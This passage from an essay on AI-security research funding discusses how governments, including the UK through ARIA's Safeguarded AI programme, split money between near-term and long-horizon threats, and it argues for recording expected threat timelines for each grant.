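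A project that runs out of time may still be useful. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that future AI researchers could finish the work, and that partial results would help people direct them. This would be most useful for theory that humans couldn't finish for decades. One commenter objects that whoever controls the computers may not choose to continue the work. Another guesses that long-term research would still be about ten times less useful if the threat arrives early. That commenter gives no calculation, but is surely right that an unfinished theory can mislead, and that the time spent on it could have gone to something people can use now.

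A government can split its budget among these positions. In the interview, Ord recommends that different people specialise, so that somebody is preparing for each plausible arrival date. That works only if they don't all shift their focus at the same time. Even ARIA, with its long horizon, has moved much of Safeguarded AI towards present-day attacks. If other agencies made similar moves, each for good reasons, the country could end up with nobody preparing for a threat in the late 2030s.

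### The missing figures

No published budget for 2025 or 2026 seems to show how any of these governments divides its AI-security research money between near and distant threats. Britain breaks down its £415m by subject, such as biosecurity and software vulnerabilities, and each subject could include both a tool for next year and research for the next decade. Ord also finds it "hard to know the full portfolio of work" in the wider community working on AI risk. He thinks the world at large does too little to prepare for early arrival and that specialists may do too little for late arrival, but has no spending figures to support either view.

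Safeguarded AI comes closest to such a split. ARIA describes the programme's work on proof tools as "long-horizon technical bets" and its applications as using what AI can already do. By May 2026, ARIA had allocated all the money for tools and still had some left for applications, but its plan gives no total for either. It has since awarded £22m to cybersecurity projects, about 37% of the programme's original £59m. The share for all applications must be higher, because that figure excludes earlier projects on physical systems.

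Dividing the money is hard partly because one project can address both near and distant threats. The proof tools could help a team build a firewall in 2027, or help somebody else return to ARIA's original plan for controlling powerful AI in the 2030s, so funders could reasonably count them under either category. To resolve this, funders could record, for each grant, when they expect the threat to arrive and when they expect somebody to use the result.

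They would also need to share these records, because no agency can estimate from its own accounts how much effort others will spend on the late threat. In the worked example, that effort was 10 units and had the largest effect.
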